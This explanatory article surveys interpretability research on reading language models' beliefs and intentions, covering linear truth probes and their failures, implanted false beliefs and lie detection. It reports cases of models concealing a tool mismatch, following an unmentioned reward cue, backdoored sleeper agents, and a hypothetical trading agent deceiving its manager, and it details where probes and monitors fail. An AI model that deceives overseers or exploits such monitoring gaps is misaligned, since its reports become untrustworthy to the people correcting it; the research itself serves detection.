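# Whether the beliefs, intentions and habits of AI systems can be read reliably

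## How a model's states are read from inside and outside

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies increasingly let them work as agents, which write and run code or search the web with little supervision. People who rely on a model want to know what it holds true, what it is trying to do and what it tends to do. They can ask it, but its answers may not be reliable. Researchers also study how the model behaves, what it writes for itself while working on a problem, and the numbers it computes along the way. Studying those numbers and the computation behind them is called interpretability.

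In one of Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, a user gives the model an arithmetic problem and asks it to use a code tool. The right answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions say that users cannot see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answers 491 without mentioning that the tool returned a different number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal activations with an activation verbalizer (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words) and a method that traces which internal features influenced the answer. The model had apparently worked out 491 before it called the tool, and relied on that result more than on the tool's.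 Signs of deception, and of an awareness that something was incorrect, appeared only when it wrote the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

Someone who saw only the reply would see a correct sum. The model's state is still unclear. A belief is a state that tracks whether a claim is true and that the model uses in what it says and does, though the tests for it are disputed. In this case, the belief would be that the tool had returned 492. An intention is an outcome that a model takes a particular action to bring about, such as keeping the user from learning about the mismatch. A habit is a stable tendency to act a certain way in a type of situation, whether or not it serves a goal. Opus 4.6 may have had one, since Anthropic's automated tests had already shown that it sometimes ignored surprising tool results.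 Which of these states can anyone read, how accurately, and in which models?

### Where activations arise

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has two parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the list it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

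h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the list once attention has added its share but the MLP has not. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore yields 4,000 activations, each of them typically thousands of numbers long. From the last layer's activation at the last position, the model computes how probable each possible next token is.

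Most numbers in the list do not stand for one thing, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a weighted combination of all the numbers, and its value rises and falls with a concept. This works for many concepts, although Barez and colleagues list representations that no single direction describes well.

### Behaviour, written reasoning and activations

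Anyone with access to a model can collect evidence from its behaviour, including its answers, the commands it runs and the files it changes. A tester can also repeat a situation with one detail altered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and always got one. When they added a line of code to the instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect is brittle, but the comparison shows, without examining the model's internals, that the model had taken in the information about the reward and that this affected its answer. A single answer would have shown much less. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum. Such monitoring works for tasks in which a harmful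 action is plainly incriminating.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Taylor and colleagues rate it as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, can read all of it. Customers of a closed model see what the company decides to show them. The text can also leave things out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring it for signs of an intent to misbehave, but concede that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

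Reading activations requires access to the running network. Anyone with the hardware can do this for open-weight families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. For closed models, only the developer and those it grants access can. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists large-scale monitoring of internal activations among its analyses. Academic groups mostly cannot check such work on the same model, and much of the published research on probes concerns Llama and Gemma models from 2024, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Routine monitoring rarely reads activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as having a second language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

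### Building a linear probe

Of the tools for reading activations, the linear probe takes the least computation. It is a simple classifier that multiplies an activation by fixed weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Language researchers have long trained such classifiers to predict linguistic properties from a network's internal representations. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work in *Probing Classifiers*, and many of the weaknesses described there also affect probes for deception.

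A probe starts from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and used about 200 simple factual statements. They presented each statement as the model's own reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They recorded the activations at layer 20 and averaged them over the reply, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true. This gave one activation h per example, labelled "honest" or "deceptive".

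The probe then gives each activation a score,

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

in which w is the list of weights and b a constant. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + e^(−s)), read as the probability that an example is deceptive, fits the labels as well as possible. The other common recipe needs no fitting: average the activations of each group, and let w be the difference between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found the two about equally accurate at telling true statements from false ones, while the difference of means gave directions with more influence on what the model went on to say. The last step is to pick a threshold and flag everything that scores above it.

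Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose two honest answers have the activations (1,0) and (2,1), and two deceptive answers have (3,2) and (4,3). The honest average is (1.5, 0.5), the deceptive average is (3.5, 2.5), and the difference is (2,2). Both coordinates get equal weight, so it does no harm to score each answer by the plain sum of its coordinates. The honest answers score 1 and 3, the deceptive ones 5 and 7, and a threshold of 4 separates them perfectly. (Logistic regression finds the same direction here.)

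Now the model gives an honest answer to a question about a novel full of liars, and its activation is (4,1). The sum is 5, so the probe flags the answer.

The four training examples could not have prevented this. The first coordinate might track how much a text is about lying, and the second whether the model itself is misleading someone. In the training data the two rise together. A probe that used only the second coordinate, with a threshold of 1.5, would also have sorted all four examples correctly, but it would have passed the answer about the novel, which a probe that used only the first would have flagged. A probe detects whatever correlates with the label, and when several things correlate with it equally well, the training data cannot show which of them the probe is detecting. Real probes make this mistake too. Natarajan and colleagues report from earlier work that probes built from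 honest and deceptive instructions often flag fiction and role-play.

### Scoring a detector

With the novel included, the three honest answers score 1, 3 and 5, and the two deceptive ones score 5 and 7. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases, here deceptive answers, that a detector flags. At a threshold of 4 it flags both, so the rate is 1. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases, here honest answers, that it flags. It flags only the one scoring 5, so the rate is one in three. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of positive and negative cases judged correctly, which gives (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. Guessing on a two-way question gives 0.5.

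All of these change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. There are six ways to pair a deceptive answer with an honest one here. The deceptive answer scores higher in five pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. None of these measures depends on the base rate (how common real cases are), but the share of alarms that are false does.

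A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless in practice. Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false alarm but misses half of the deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Llama-3.3-70B. The model lied by denying that it knew the answers to hazardous questions, though it had been shown to know them. A probe at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well, but it caught none of them at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

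An AUROC far below 0.5 is also easy to misread as a sign that a model is hiding the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward answered falsely in every rival trial examined. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials, almost perfectly backwards. But with an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe may have learned either. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit could still be read from them. This second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt, but the first probe's low score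 did not show that the bit was missing from the activations.

All these measures need cases whose true label is known, and such cases are hard to get for deception. One solution is the model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw or secret so that detection methods can be tested on it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, in depth and apply the lessons to others (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Al Zami and colleagues used a model organism called Gender-Secret, which knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models with a secret and ten without, and an audit flags eight of the first ten and one of the second ten. The audit's true-positive rate is 0.8, its false-positive rate is 0.1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.85. These figures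 assume that the training had its intended effect, but Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to lie often do not hold the belief they deny.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable from an activation if a probe can recover it. The model uses the property if its later computation depends on it. A property can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it, just as a clerk may note the colour of every envelope but sort the post by address.

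To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation and watch the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, which becomes h + αv. In the toy example, adding 2 × (1,1) to the honest point (2,1) moves it to (4,3), where a deceptive answer sat. If the model now deceives more often, and adding a random vector of the same size has no such effect, the direction influences behaviour. Researchers can also remove a direction. Removing the component along (1,1) sends all four training points to (0.5, −0.5), so the honest and deceptive groups can no longer be told apart. A third method is to copy activations from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B judge the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced single activations with those computed for the same claim about Toronto. At a few positions and layers, the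 swap shifted the model's answer towards "true". They also added and subtracted truth directions. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced part of that steering work and came within 0.03 of the original figures.

Many directions that a probe can read fail such tests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer falsely. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Only two of the 16 features the probe weighted most were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.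 Even the effective removals mostly pushed the model's answers towards "false", whatever the facts were, rather than making it honest.

How well a probe performs gives some hint of whether the model uses the representation it reads. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares three directions that predict when a model will give way and change its answer. Removing those that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first predicted significantly better than chance. Removing the one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a cut-off, and a weak probe does not prove that the model makes no use of a representation. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers where probes recovered little about the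 count, yet swapping the activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping the activations had little effect on the answer.

Steering results can also be hard to interpret. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model holds the same information elsewhere, and adding one may change behaviour by altering several features at once. Barez and colleagues accept a successful intervention as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

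A correlation may be enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model organism that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off a hidden harmful policy. The probe's direction came from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no", with no example of the trigger or the harm. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The alarm doesn't require showing that the model uses that direction, but it works only while the correlation holds in the cases where it is used.

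## Belief and probes for truth

A probe used as an alarm only needs to correlate with what it detects, but for an internal state to count as a belief, it must also affect what the model says and does. Philosophers and engineers test for such a state in different ways, and their tests can give different results on the same model.

### What counts as a belief

Many philosophers treat a belief as an internal state that plays the right role. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two principles in their theories. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with. For example, certain cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are present. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. The information principle seems to work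 well for perception but poorly for concepts such as democracy, and the use principle leaves many cases undecided, so theories increasingly draw on both. In a language model, researchers can test for information with a probe, and for use by steering the model along a direction or removing that direction.

Other philosophers look for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of behaviour. Donald Davidson named this project radical interpretation in 1973. His interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or beliefs and works out both from what the speaker does. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition. On this view, a belief is a pattern in behaviour that need not correspond to anything inside the system. David Lewis's 1974 version allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the subject, which brings it closer to the study of activations.

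Researchers who study lie detection need a definition of belief that they can apply to thousands of answers. A common one is that a model believes what it consistently asserts when it isn't under pressure to lie. To find out what that is, the tester asks the same question in several wordings, without giving the model a role to play or a reason to answer falsely. If the model consistently names Canberra as the capital of Australia in these tests, but names Sydney when its instructions reward that answer, "Sydney" counts as a lie.

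This definition requires no access to activations, but it has two problems. A model that repeats one falsehood in every setting counts as believing it, even if training has only instilled a reflex. It is also hard to establish that nothing is pressuring the model, because no wording guarantees a neutral question. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an early critique of truth probes, points out that a model can base its reply on anything a prompt contains or leaves out.

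The accounts can attribute different beliefs to a model such as Gender-Secret, the model organism that knows the user's gender and denies knowing it. If it also denies this under neutral questioning, the denial counts as its belief under the lie-detection definition. But if an internal state still tracks the gender and affects which pronouns the model picks, that state would be the belief under the internal account, and an interpreter in Davidson's tradition would have to weigh the pronouns against the denials.

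Some researchers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and that it "knows" things in the way an encyclopaedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, so researchers have to test whether a given model does so. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the model has a mind.

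### Four standards for an internal belief

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), later set out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* what an internal representation would need to count as belief-like. They recommend looking inside the model because its behaviour offers less evidence than a person's does. An economist can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model has no evident use for the money. Today's agents, which write and run code, leave more behaviour to study than the chatbots of 2024 did. Looking inside still has an advantage, because researchers can examine a model's internals more completely than anyone can examine a human brain.

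Their standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are right about claims the model is in a good position to know. Davidson held that an interpreter must begin by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are largely true, starting with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Without that assumption, nothing the speaker did would support one interpretation over another. A truth probe needs a similar assumption, so its test statements have to concern settled facts rather than open questions such as whether humans have free will.

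Coherence means that the readings fit together. If a probe reads "seven is larger than two" as believed and "two is smaller than seven" as disbelieved, it is hard to say what the model believes. The method should also work on combinations, so that someone who can read the model's view of two claims can also read its view of both joined by "and". A tester can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't include both that it is even and that it is odd.

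Uniformity means that one way of reading beliefs works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly to help the interpreter. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject, where a reading would be most valuable.

The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using the representation. This is difficult to test for beliefs in general, because true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a deceiver, who will say different things.

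### Attitudes to propositions

Chalmers wants to read more than single concepts from a model. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a reading of the complete proposition wouldn't show the model's attitude to it, since the model could believe it, aim to make it true or suppose it for the sake of argument. His long-term goal is what he calls thought logging, a system that lists a model's attitudes as they arise. For a chess player, a simple log would record the goal of winning, the judgement, held with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, and the goal of making that move.

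Existing probes can read only a small part of what an AI system believes and intends. An ordinary probe reads one proposition, and training it requires examples already known to be true or false. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes so that they didn't need a separate one for each proposition. One probe finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third determines which name belongs with which country. Together they can output "Greg lives in Italy". This method works in small artificial worlds and reads only belief-like states. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

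In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that such readings can't establish a belief without observing how the system acts in many settings. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A barrister may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial and act on it throughout without believing it. Acceptance guides action, applies across subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so a representation of it could pass most of the four standards. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the situation. Training a probe on statements labelled true or false doesn't expose it to this difference.

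They draw a parallel from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and researchers had studied this by applying signals to the fish's whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce much more localized signals. When researchers applied signals like these, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The objection is compatible with reading activations, which Friedman and Duede say can be valuable. But it is a strong reason to doubt readings taken from a single kind of prompt, and most truth probes have started from such readings.

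### Information, common opinion and roles

Most of what a model has learned is stored in its weights and stays inactive until something in the text triggers it. Chalmers compares this to the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person keeps while asleep. A probe reads only activations, which correspond to judgements the model is making now.

Even an active state can carry information without being a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster predicts well by reversing whatever the uncle says. All the information comes from the uncle, but he doesn't believe the forecasts and buys shares based on his own mistaken views. A probe is trained to match labels, so it may likewise extract the right answer from numbers that the model uses in some other way or doesn't use at all.

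Common opinion is harder to separate from truth, because the labels for a truth probe have to come from claims that nearly everyone accepts. For such claims, "true" coincides with "found in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". One early training set included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely taught but not clearly true. A probe for popular opinion would do better on that item than a probe for truth. Well-known misconceptions can help tell the two apart, but they can't cover open questions, where the difference matters most.

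Finally, the activation may reflect a role the model is playing. A model writing lines for a flat-earther has to keep track of what the character would say. If an internal state marks "the earth is flat" as the right thing to assert next, a probe trained only on straightforward answers would classify that state as a belief.

### The negation test

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an influential truth probe in 2023. As Levinstein and Herrmann describe it, they collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions, about half of them true. They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, and recorded its activations. Their probe was a neural network with four layers, small but able to pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. It did fairly well, which suggested that OPT-6.7B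 represented truth in general, not just within particular subjects.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results. They then noticed that the statements contained hardly any negations, so they negated sentences like "The earth orbits the sun" to get "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and tested the probes on those. The ranges below cover three of the model's late layers.

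| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negated sets in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, with negations on the other subject in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and most of the probes did worse. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence but leaves most of its words in place. A probe that tracks whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together will label both versions true and be wrong about one. If the probes had ignored the "not", they would have been right on roughly 18% of the negated scientific facts, since every correct label would have become an error. They scored about 40%, so they didn't ignore the "not" completely, but they weren't tracking truth either.

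The bottom row is stronger evidence against the method, because those probes were trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on hundreds of labelled negations about the other subject. A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should not have needed those examples. The test shows that these probes failed to find such a representation, but not that LLaMA lacked one.

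### A search without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a way to avoid labels in 2022. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on coherence alone. It takes pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe that gives each a number p between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe which statement is true. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

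The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every claim, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two numbers is close to 0. As a side effect, the numbers don't measure how confident the model is. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

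Burns and colleagues reported that their method was often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. That raised the hope of detecting when a model's output contradicts what it represents internally. But accuracy was 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the same design as today's chatbots.

The trouble is that truth is only one of many features that reverse when a sentence is negated. "Bats are blind" is false, though many people believe it. Here are five imaginary probes applied to it and to its negation:

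| What the probe reads | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| What most people say | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Absence of the word "not" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Nothing (always undecided) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (always yes) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.94 |

The loss rules out the last two and is equally low for the others. A probe can reach zero loss with any yes-or-no feature that it can recover from the activations. If the feature f is 1 or 0 for each pair, and the probe outputs f for the statement and 1 − f for its negation, the first term becomes (f − f)², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either f or 1 − f is zero. The feature could be one particular person's opinion, or even a coin toss assigned to each pair. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the loss is zero for every pair. Herrmann and Levinstein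 credit Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues with a similar argument in 2023.

Training can produce a probe that detects the wrong feature. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30B, the loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, close to its minimum, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% here because the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and the tester picks whichever gives the higher accuracy. At one layer the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it was detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem and rescaled the activations of each group to hide the grammatical form, but the rescaling failed on these sentences. A better rescaling might prevent the probe from detecting "not", but the probe could still detect popular opinion instead of truth.

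### More than one truth direction

Marks and Tegmark used a difference-of-means probe, which needs statements labelled true or false. Their data included negated and combined statements, and they found that the direction separating true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negated wordings.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues offers an explanation, which Friedman and Duede summarise. They found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A toy example in two dimensions shows what follows. Let the first coordinate be the general direction and the second the one that depends on wording:

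- true affirmative sentence: (1, 2)
- false affirmative sentence: (−1, −2)
- true negated sentence: (1, −2)
- false negated sentence: (−1, 2)

Training a probe only on affirmative sentences gives no basis for preferring one coordinate to the other. If the probe adds the two, it scores the affirmative sentences 3 and −3, which is correct, but the negated ones −1 and 1, which is backwards. A probe that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right. So the early probes may have failed on negations even though a general truth direction existed.

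Results have improved since. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a classifier that read layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and told unambiguous true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Truth was easiest to read in the early to middle layers. In later layers, either the information was lost or a linear classifier could no longer pick it out. The early probes on LLaMA 30B had all read late layers.

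Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects. The results were most encouraging in single heads, which suggests that a belief-like state can be easier to find before the model combines the heads' outputs. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a suitable role. However, coherence was only moderate, the same weakness that the negation test exposed. If rewording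 a claim can still change a probe's reading, a single reading is poor evidence of what the model believes.

A state can also be spread over many positions in a text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict, partway through a model's written reasoning, its final answer to a multiple-choice question. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, linear probes on single activations did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn which positions matter and pool their activations, succeeded. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that it was applied to the wrong token. Even a successful probe predicts only the model's eventual answer, which may be false.

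### Implanted facts

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief has to be over time. One way to study this is to give a model a belief and then try to talk the model out of it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three ways of implanting a claim: putting it in a persuasive system prompt, editing the model's weights at selected places, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

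They then measured how deep the belief went. They tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it kept to the claim when told that its training contained something false, and through a four-turn debate with another model. Finally, they checked whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

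Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claims, and some tried to persuade the challenger. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, more reasoning made almost no difference. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Whether it believed the law depended on which task the tester chose, a case that Chalmers, following Eric Schwitzgebel, would call in-between believing.

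Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on model activations for 200 general-knowledge statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes mostly classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. They did so both for the models trained on documents and for the prompted models, whose belief collapsed under pressure. This supports Friedman and Duede, since the probes gave much the same result for firm and flimsy beliefs, and telling the two apart required arguing with the model.

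A stricter probe did find a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. Even when a probe classifies a claim as false, the model does not necessarily disbelieve it, because the probe partly responded to how "normal" a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

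Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce equally deep beliefs through a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new facts in the tag. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were weaker under push-back than beliefs trained in individually.

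Sutradhar and Roger also read the activations, using a method that translates a middle layer's activation into the words it makes more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed a false fact from the tag, but hardly appeared in the trained model. Slocum and colleagues' probes had classified prompted falsehoods as true, while this method showed that an untrained model represented them as false. The models and prompts differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on a single type of reading. Sutradhar and Roger say only that the model "behaves as if" it believes. In one version they also rewarded it for never mentioning the tag, and they warn that this makes their behavioural measure harder to trust.

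These studies show that a false belief can be as stable as knowledge from ordinary training, at least when the belief is plausible. We therefore cannot judge whether a belief is true by how stable it is, and a truth probe that reads such a belief correctly will classify a falsehood as true.

### Truth directions that shift during a conversation

Slocum and colleagues changed a model's weights or gave it a prompt designed to persuade. An ordinary-looking conversation can also reverse a probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They fed the model each question with each possible answer and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Then they computed a margin,

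margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

summed over the questions. It is positive when the probe mostly favours the facts and negative when its readings have turned round.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the model gave a couple of reversed answers. Within three turns, the probe's margin on new science questions went from clearly positive to negative. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way. The probe had probably learned which answer is correct for the assistant to give, which in ordinary conversations is the factual one.

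So Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included. A similar remedy worked in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, where fitting the truth probe on both kinds of conversation restored a perfect score, but it wasn't enough here. They replayed a scripted conversation in which the model appears to talk about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions related to that conversation, the improved probe's margin turned negative, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. A conversation about the model's own consciousness had a similar effect, although the "factual" answers there are open to dispute.

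The probe's readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same, which makes the problem hard to notice. Someone who tested the probe on a few known facts during the conversation would find that it worked, even though it was marking true claims under discussion as false and false ones as true.

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the representations follow a role than that the model changed its mind. In a scripted argument between two models, one asserting that they are conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung with each change of speaker. Replaying a script that another model had written moved the readings about as much as a live conversation did, while science-fiction stories moved them much less. Beliefs don't usually reverse with every change of speaker, so the swings look more like Bratman's acceptance, or like a record of what the current speaker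 would say.

The evidence comes from only a few conversations, and a much smaller model from the same family, Gemma 3 4B, showed little change. The probe read activations after an answer was already in the text, so the experiment can't show that the representations it tracked cause the model's answers. In steering experiments at a different position, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method did no better. In long conversations it usually scored below chance on the topic under discussion, and it was sometimes unreliable even on general facts.

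This failure is a problem for a lie detector, which looks for a gap between what a model says and what it represents as true. In the chakra conversation, the probe's reading changed along with the model's answers, so the gap closed even as the answers became false. Either the model no longer had a contrary belief to detect, or it had one and the probe was tracking the role the model was playing.

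## Intention and the detection of lies

Detecting a lie requires reading what a model holds true and comparing it with what the model says. Many researchers skip the comparison and train a probe directly on examples of honest and deceptive answers. What the probe learns then depends heavily on what the person labelling the examples meant by "deceptive".

### Errors, lies and deception

A language model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Suppose a model working as a trading agent receives a confidential tip about a merger, illegally buys shares because of it, and then has to explain the purchase to its manager. If it gives the wrong date because it misread its own log, it makes an error, since it believes what it says. It lies if it denies having had inside information while internally representing the tip as something it received.

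The agent could also say only that shares in the sector had been rising, which is true. If it said this to make the manager think the purchase was based on public information, it would be deceiving the manager without lying. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. It becomes strategic deception when the agent does this to achieve a further goal, such as keeping control of the account.

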